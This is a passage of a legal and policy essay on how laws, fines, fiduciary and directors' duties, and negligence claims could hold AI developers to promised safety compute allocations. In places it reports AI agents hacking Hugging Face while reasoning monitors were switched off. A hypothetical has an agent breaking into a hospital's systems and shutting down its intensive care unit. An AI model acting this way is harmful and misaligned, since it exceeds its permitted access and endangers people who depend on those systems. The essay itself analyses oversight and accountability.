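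These comparisons assume that the company is certain to be caught and fined the maximum. If the chance of getting caught were one in ten, the fine would have to be $2.78 billion to deter the one-quarter shortfall. The Commission must also keep fines proportionate, and would presumably save the largest for violations more serious than a missed compute target.

Besides paying a fine, a company may lose customers, staff or investors if a public authority finds that it broke a safety promise. These losses could easily exceed $1 million, which is probably the best argument that SB 53's penalties have some effect. But these losses depend on publicity, and OpenAI kept growing after the press reported that its Superalignment team had not received the compute it was promised.

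A better penalty would depend on the amount of compute withheld. A law could set the maximum fine at twice the market price of that compute, which in this example is $556 million. It could also require the company to give the safety team the missing compute plus 50%, so after a shortfall of 0.30 units it would have to deliver an extra 0.45 units in the next quarter. This would compensate the safety team, whereas a fine goes to the government.

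### Orders and market restrictions

SB 53's enforcement section provides for civil penalties but doesn't mention court orders requiring a developer to carry out its framework. The Attorney General might still be able to get such an order on another legal basis, because SB 53's duties add to those under other laws.

The EU has stronger powers. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that does not comply with such a request can face the 3 percent fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model.

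Article 93 is also the closest existing route to a legally binding allocation plan. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers during that dialogue to make commitments that reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. For example, a company under investigation for weak monitoring could offer to assign 40 engineers and a fixed number of chips to the problem for a year.

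This route depends on the company making an offer, and it starts with concern about a particular risk, so it doesn't suit routine planning. The commitments also have to be mitigation measures. Chips for a misuse filter would qualify easily, but chips for long-term research might not.

Taking a model off the market would cost a company far more than most fines, but it would also harm customers who depend on the model. The penalty only makes sense for a grave danger, and a regulator is unlikely to impose it over a shortfall of 0.3 units in a safety team's compute. Companies can expect this, so the threat won't do much to protect a quarterly compute budget. A company could also keep using a withdrawn model for its own research, where some of the worst risks may arise.

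### Conditions on training

None of the four laws requires an authority to approve a training run in advance. The EU code comes closest. Its signatories agree to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but they make that judgment themselves.

A government could instead make large training runs conditional on following the allocation plan. Before starting a run above a certain size, a company would have to show that its safety teams had received their planned compute in the previous quarter. If they hadn't, it would have to make up the shortfall first. Bank regulators used a similar condition when they stopped Wells Fargo from expanding in certain areas until it corrected its resolution plan.

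The company's loss could be substantial. Based on Anthropic's reported spending for the second quarter, 25% of its compute costs about $15 million a day. If a training run needed that much compute and the condition delayed it by 18 days, the compute it would have used in that time would be worth about as much as the $278 million the company had withheld. The company would probably put the chips to other uses in the meantime, so its real loss would come from finishing its next model later, which might matter more than the money in a close race.

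This is probably the most effective remedy for a missed allocation, because it applies to the work that competes with safety for chips. But a mistake is harder to undo than a mistaken fine, which can be refunded, because a company can't recover a month's lead once it is lost. The condition should therefore depend on facts an auditor can check quickly, such as chip-hours delivered, and leave disputes about research quality for later.

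### Whistleblowers

Employees who notice a shortfall may be afraid to report it. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger or has violated the law.

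An allocation plan would make the second of these grounds much more useful. A researcher who hasn't received the promised chips would struggle to show that the shortfall creates a specific danger of catastrophe. But if the promise is in the framework, failing to keep it is itself a violation, and the researcher only needs reasonable cause to believe that it happened. The queue times and compute totals discussed earlier could provide reasonable cause.

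The protection is fairly strong in court. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. That would let a neglected safety team reach the board without going through the executive who denied its request for chips.

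The whistleblower protection does not cover contractors, because the legislature removed them during drafting. Staff outside risk management have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations but not of dangers that are legal. The protection applies to reports made to authorities and people inside the company, so an employee who tells a newspaper about missing compute takes a much larger risk.

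In the EU, signatories of the code promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblowing directive has also given enforceable protection to staff with contracts under EU law, according to Kodama and Chen. But most of the people who decide how frontier developers use their chips work in the US.

### False statements

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their framework. If a company reports that safety research got 8 percent of its compute but its log shows 5 percent, the Attorney General can use the log to prove the statement false.

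The case is much weaker if the company never defined its terms. The hypothetical developer could argue that any figure from 3.6 to 14.6 percent was reasonable and given in good faith. Standard definitions would therefore help enforcement as much as higher penalties would.

A ban on false statements also works better for reports than for promises. Suppose SB 53 had been in force when OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute in 2023. The promise was in an announcement, so it might not have counted as part of a framework. OpenAI's later failure to deliver would not by itself have made the promise false, and the Attorney General would probably have needed evidence that OpenAI never intended to keep it. By contrast, a statement in 2024 that the company had delivered a certain share would have been true or false on the day it was made.

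### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

Federal policy could strengthen the state laws or remove them. At the end of 2025, a presidential executive order sought to limit states' power to regulate AI, and states that didn't comply risked losing federal broadband money, as Government Technology reported. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their requirements, companies could go back to treating their frameworks as voluntary.

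A 2026 federal proposal, as described by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), would have the federal government license and oversee independent organisations that large frontier developers would hire to audit them. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Auditors who approved everything their clients did could lose their licences, which partly answers the worry that a company won't rehire a strict auditor. But as with the Illinois audits, the results would depend on how precise the plans were.

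The federal government's main step so far is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, the president and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It does not set an amount of compute for safety, and nobody can enforce it in court.

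A company could still use the accord's arrangements to supervise an allocation plan. The committee could approve the amounts, and the auditor could compare them with the compute log. If the company falsely claimed to have kept to the plan, California's ban on false statements might apply, even though the accord creates no legal duty.

A federal law on allocation plans could be short. It would list what a plan must contain, make each quarter's figures binding, require notice before a cut, and set penalties in proportion to the compute shortfall.

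## Duties of care as a way to bind developers

A company that gives its safety team half the chips it promised might breach a duty that courts already enforce, even without a new federal law. Drivers, pension trustees and company directors all owe such duties, but what each must do, and for whom, differs.

A driver must take reasonable care not to hit a cyclist, and a cyclist injured by a careless driver can sue for negligence. The driver doesn't otherwise have to serve the cyclist's interests. A trustee who manages the cyclist's pension owes a much more demanding duty, called a fiduciary duty, because the cyclist has handed over the money and can't easily watch what happens to it. The trustee must manage the money competently, which is the duty of care, and put the cyclist's interests first, which is the duty of loyalty. A trustee who invests the pension in a cousin's company as a favour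 breaches the duty of loyalty even if the company does well.

A negligence claim also usually requires damage, so nobody could sue over a cancelled safety experiment until an accident happened. Fiduciary duties are more attractive for catastrophic risks because a court can remove a bad trustee while the trust still has money.

### The pension model

Pension trustees, like a board that approves a safety allocation plan, divide limited resources among uses with uncertain returns, for people who may not see the results for decades.

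Most US states have adopted the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law for trusts. The Idaho Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* requires a trustee to invest "as a prudent investor would", with "reasonable care, skill and caution". Courts look at each investment as part of the whole portfolio, and the Maine Legislature's *Maine Uniform Prudent Investor Act* requires them to judge a decision by the facts at the time, "not by hindsight".

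A trustee's duty of care concerns how the trustee makes decisions, not how the investments perform. A trustee who takes advice, spreads the money across hundreds of companies and loses 15 percent in a crash has probably complied with the law. One who puts everything into a single stock on a friend's tip has probably broken it, even if the stock gains 40 percent and there is no loss to recover. This test suits AI safety well because a court can examine how a board decided to allocate 8 percent of compute to safety without knowing whether 8 percent was right.

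Other states' versions set out the duty in detail. The Wisconsin Legislature requires trustees to act solely for the beneficiaries, treat them impartially and incur only reasonable costs. The Texas Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* lets trustees delegate investment decisions but requires them to review the agent's work periodically. Mississippi trustees must make a reasonable effort to verify the relevant facts, according to Pocket Law. The Hawaii Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* has sections on diversification and on what a new trustee must do first.

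ERISA, the 1974 law that governs most private-sector pensions in the US, requires fiduciaries to act with the skill of a prudent person familiar with such work, so they can breach their duty through ignorance even if they mean well. They must also follow the pension plan's documents where these are consistent with the law. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), the Supreme Court held that fiduciaries have a continuing duty to monitor investments after choosing them. Plan members, other fiduciaries and the Secretary of Labor can sue, and a fiduciary who breaches the duty is personally liable for the resulting losses to the fund. But ERISA doesn't require a written investment policy.

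The UK's Pensions Act 1995 and its regulations require trustees of most workplace pension schemes to write a statement of investment principles. It covers the kinds of investment, the balance between them, the risks and the expected return. The trustees must first take written expert advice and consult the employer, but they can't give the employer a veto over investments. They must review the statement at least every three years, and without delay after a significant change in investment policy. They must follow it as far as is reasonably practicable.

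The table turns these rules into duties for an AI developer's board. The safety wording is invented.

| Rule for trustees | Source | Safety equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Use care, skill and caution | Uniform Act, ERISA | The board sets safety staff, money and compute as a prudent person who understands frontier AI would |
| Consider the whole portfolio | Uniform Act | A failed experiment is not a breach if it made sense as part of the plan |
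| Verify the facts | Uniform Act | Someone independent checks the test results and compute records behind the plan |
| Diversify unless there is a good reason not to | Uniform Act | No single line of research gets the whole safety budget without a written reason |
| Review what you take over | Uniform Act | A new board reviews the plan within 60 days |
| Act only for the beneficiaries | Uniform Act, ERISA | Directors do not cut safety resources to raise profits |
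| Be impartial | Uniform Act | Directors weigh the interests of customers, bystanders and people who may face the risk later |
| Keep costs reasonable | Uniform Act | Audits and experiments cost no more than their purpose justifies |
| Delegate carefully | Uniform Act | The head of safety research makes daily decisions within written limits, and the board reviews them |
| Keep monitoring | ERISA | The board compares planned and actual amounts every quarter |
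| Follow the documents | ERISA | The company delivers the amounts in the plan |
| Write a statement and review it | UK | The board revises the written plan every year and after any major change in its models |
| Take advice and consult, without a veto | UK | The board takes outside technical advice and hears the head of product, who cannot block an increase |
| Judge without hindsight | Uniform Act | Courts consider what the board knew when it decided |

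A duty of loyalty would change the law far more than the other entries in the table. Trustees can act only for their beneficiaries because they hold the money on the beneficiaries' behalf, but a developer's chips belong to a company whose investors expect a profit.

Courts would also have fewer benchmarks for judging a developer than for judging a trustee. They can compare a trustee's decisions with decades of market returns and with what thousands of other trustees do. There are only a few frontier developers, and if they all spend too little on safety, comparing them with each other sets a low standard. A court could still establish whether the board took advice, checked the facts and wrote down its reasons, which are most of the requirements in the table.

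### Directors' duty of oversight

Directors of Delaware corporations, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, already owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders. One of these is a duty of oversight, named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. Directors may be liable if they utterly failed to set up a reporting system, or set one up and consciously failed to monitor it (Beresford Booth, *What Is A Caremark Claim?*, 2026).

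*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the best-known case in which such a claim survived. Blue Bell ice cream caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. According to the complaint, as summarised in Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, the board had no committee for food safety, set aside no regular time to discuss it and didn't expect managers to report on it. The directors pointed to the company's compliance with food regulations. The court replied that this didn't show the board itself was monitoring safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

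An AI developer whose board never discussed catastrophic risk would be in a similar position to Blue Bell. But most boards do more than Blue Bell's did, and an oversight claim against them is very hard to win. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes a judge who called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed a stockholder claim over a panel that blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet in January 2024. The board had discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The stockholders spent 95 pages describing reports that they called red flags. Zurn ruled that they had to show that a red flag warned of lawbreaking or serious harm to the company, that directors ignored it in bad faith, which requires more than gross negligence,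 and that the harm was closely connected to it.

Zurn's ruling in the Boeing case makes it harder to enforce an allocation plan through directors' duties, because it separates business risk from legal risk. Unless a law requires otherwise, directors have wide discretion over how much effort to put into preventing a danger. Zurn treated Boeing's monthly production targets as business decisions, and a court would probably treat a developer's division of chips between products and safety research the same way.

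But directors have no discretion to let a company knowingly break the law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so if a company's framework stated the amounts of effort and compute it would devote to safety, a shortfall could violate the law instead of being only a business matter. A director who knew about the violation and did nothing would be much more exposed to liability.

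No Delaware court appears to have tested this. Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported no final Delaware decisions applying the duty to failures of AI governance as of June 2026. A lawsuit filed in November accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags about AI, but the alleged violations concern copyright and biometric data (Eslinger 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). Plaintiffs can cite clear laws on those subjects, but no law specifies how much safety research is enough.

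Only stockholders can bring an oversight claim of this kind, and they sue on the company's behalf. They must either ask the board to sue first or show that most directors couldn't decide fairly whether to sue. *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that the stockholders in the Boeing case had to show this using board minutes and other company records before they could demand further evidence.

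Any damages go to the company. An earlier suit over two Boeing crashes that killed 346 people ended in a $237.5 million payment to Boeing, not to the victims' families. Boeing also agreed to create the safety committee, whose records helped the directors win the second case. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for critical risks, have a process for escalating problems and record how they dealt with them. An allocation plan with named owners and a log of exceptions would follow much of this advice, so directors have reason to want one for their own protection.

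### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its founding document.

The public can't enforce that duty, even though it sounds like a duty to the public. Only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2 percent. In a private company worth $1 trillion, 2 percent is $20 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, which would lower the threshold to $2 million and let far more investors sue.

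Stockholders who sued would still have little chance of winning, because they would have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest or made a choice that no person of sound judgment would approve. Directors could probably defend a safety share of either 2 or 20 percent. The balancing duty mainly protects directors against stockholders who object to putting safety ahead of profit, and it does little to stop directors from putting profit first.

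### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on certain conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), directors of the for-profit company may consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The controlling nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it.

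The agreement sets no amount of staff or compute for safety research, but it requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, whatever staff, models and other support the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The nonprofit could use this clause to get its own engineers and compute for checking the company's safety work. It is less clear that it could demand compute for the company's own safety researchers, because the clause covers support for the nonprofit.

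Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found no public evidence that the OpenAI nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The members of the nonprofit's safety committee all work part-time. The coalition wants OpenAI to publish specific figures for the committee's resources so that outsiders can track them over time.

When the attorneys general approved the restructuring, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Some evidence came in 2026, when the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. But the two boards still overlap heavily. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that, with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, appointed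 in September 2026, only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board.

It is up to the attorneys general to enforce these promises. Under California's agreement, disputes go to a San Francisco court. An attorney general would have to show that OpenAI broke a specific promise, for example because its directors considered revenue when deciding a safety issue. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions it counts as safety and security issues. OpenAI could therefore argue that dividing compute is an ordinary business decision.

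The attorneys general of California and Delaware have good access to information about OpenAI. California's attorney general can meet OpenAI's senior managers every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Both attorneys general have also subpoenaed OpenAI since its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (CBS News) and *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

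Attorneys general in other states are using other powers. Alabama's attorney general is investigating whether OpenAI's lack of safeguards broke state law. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Subpoenas don't show that OpenAI did anything wrong, but they could produce compute records that private claimants would struggle to get.

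### Negligence

Anyone a developer injures can sue for negligence, whether or not they own shares or use its products. They have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care, and that this caused their injury. People who lose only money often can't recover it. If a rogue AI agent shut down a payment company, for example, a shop that lost a day's sales might get nothing.

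US courts sometimes decide what is reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. A court could therefore find a developer careless for rejecting the safety measure in the earlier example, which cost 1 and was worth 5 to society but only 0.5 to the developer.

A written plan can help either side in a lawsuit. The developer can use it to show that it studied the danger and chose carefully. The injured person can use it to show that the developer knew about the danger and, for example, thought safety research needed 8 percent of its compute but gave it only 4 percent. US courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care, not as the legal standard. If the rules were the standard, companies would have a reason to keep them vague, as they already have under SB 53.

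A specific missing precaution is usually better evidence that a developer breached its duty of care than a low share of compute for safety. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity test on 27 June 2026, more than a week before the attack on Hugging Face, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The monitors that read the models' reasoning weren't running on those tests. A court could decide whether a careful developer would have turned them on, and it wouldn't have to decide how much compute OpenAI should give to safety.

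Legal scholars disagree about how much negligence liability can achieve. Bryan Choi, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), favours it because it directs attention to the people who build AI systems and the care they take. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), thinks it is too narrow because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer can take every known precaution and still create a serious danger. He proposes holding developers liable for some harms even if they were careful, and adding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. His approach would give companies a reason to fund research into precautions that don't exist yet, which is also the work an allocation plan is best placed to protect.

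### Treating developers as fiduciaries

A more ambitious option is to make technology companies fiduciaries by law. Jack Balkin's *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) compares companies that collect personal data to doctors and lawyers. Users depend on these companies, reveal a great deal to them and can't easily check what they do. Balkin therefore thinks the companies should owe their users duties similar to those of a doctor or lawyer.

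Lina Khan and David Pozen object in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the directors of these companies already owe loyalty to stockholders, so a social network that makes money by keeping people online can't put both its users and its investors first. They also worry that calling the companies fiduciaries would make them look more trustworthy than they are and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking them up.

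Balkin answers that directors can pursue profit only within the law, so they would have to respect any legal duty to users. Delaware courts support him. Zurn's Boeing ruling cites an earlier decision that directors can't be loyal to a company by knowingly having it break the law for profit. But Khan and Pozen are right that the incentives would remain, and directors under pressure from investors would read the duty to users as narrowly as they could.

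The proposal fits AI assistants quite well, since people confide in them as they would in a doctor. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues argue in *AI Loyalty* (2020) that AI systems should be designed to serve their users' interests and be open about any conflicts of interest. But loyalty to users offers little protection against catastrophic risk. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon is also a user, and most of the people endangered may never have used the product.

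The duty would therefore have to cover the whole public. A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous to sue, so the law already has an attorney general act for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" and Delaware's attorney general as their representative.

It is harder to say what loyalty to everyone would require. A patient waiting for a new cancer drug might want AI research to go as fast as possible, while a healthy person might prefer to wait ten years for safer models. A developer that owed loyalty to both could justify almost any division of its compute. The impartiality rule in trust law would require the developer to consider both people, but wouldn't determine how it should divide the compute.

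A duty of care alone would be more workable. The law could require directors to prepare the plan carefully, monitor it and give reasons for changing it. It could also let an attorney general enforce these requirements for the public. Directors could still try to make a profit, so Khan and Pozen's objection would have much less force. The duty wouldn't guarantee a generous safety budget, but courts could apply it without deciding what is best for humanity.

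### A safety share that halves

Suppose a developer's board approves a plan that gives safety research 8 percent of all compute. Over the next year, managers move chips to a popular product, and the share falls to 4 percent. The board's quarterly papers include the figures, but its minutes record no discussion of them. One of the developer's AI agents then breaks into a hospital's computers and shuts down its intensive care unit. Patients are injured, and the developer loses customers.

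Under a pension-style duty of care, the attorney general could have acted before the break-in, because the board's failure to monitor its own plan would already have been a breach. A court could have ordered the directors to review the shortfall and either restore the 8 percent or justify the cut.

**Oversight.** Stockholders could get the minutes and sue on the company's behalf. This board is in a better position than Blue Bell's because it had a reporting system. The board's silence looks bad, but the stockholders would have to prove that the directors consciously ignored a warning, and a falling percentage in a table probably isn't enough. The case would be much stronger if the 8 percent was in the company's SB 53 framework and a lawyer had told the board that the company was violating the framework. Even then, the stockholders would have to connect the missing compute to the break-in.

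If the developer is a public benefit corporation, stockholders with a large enough stake could argue that directors who never discussed the cut can't have met their balancing duty. The argument is reasonable but probably wouldn't lead to damages. Under Delaware law, directors without a conflict of interest don't act in bad faith merely by failing to balance, unless the company's founding document says otherwise.

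Under an agreement like OpenAI's, an attorney general would have to show that the cut was a safety decision and that the directors considered profit when they allowed it. Minutes that don't mention profit wouldn't prove that they did, though managers' emails about the product might.

The injured patients could sue for negligence without owning shares, and the plan would help them show that the company knew about the danger. The main obstacle is causation. If the chance of such a break-in was 10 percent with the halved share and would have been 7 percent with the full one, the missing compute would explain only three in ten such break-ins. Courts usually require a cause to be more likely than not, so the patients would win on this point only if the full share would have cut the chance by more than half. Gan's main example falls well short of that reduction, even though it nearly triples the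 safety share. The patients would have a stronger case if they could find a specific safeguard that the company had postponed for lack of chips and that would probably have stopped the agent.

Most of these claims would be weaker if the directors had briefly discussed the fall, taken advice and recorded a sensible reason for accepting it, even though safety research would have had the same number of chips.
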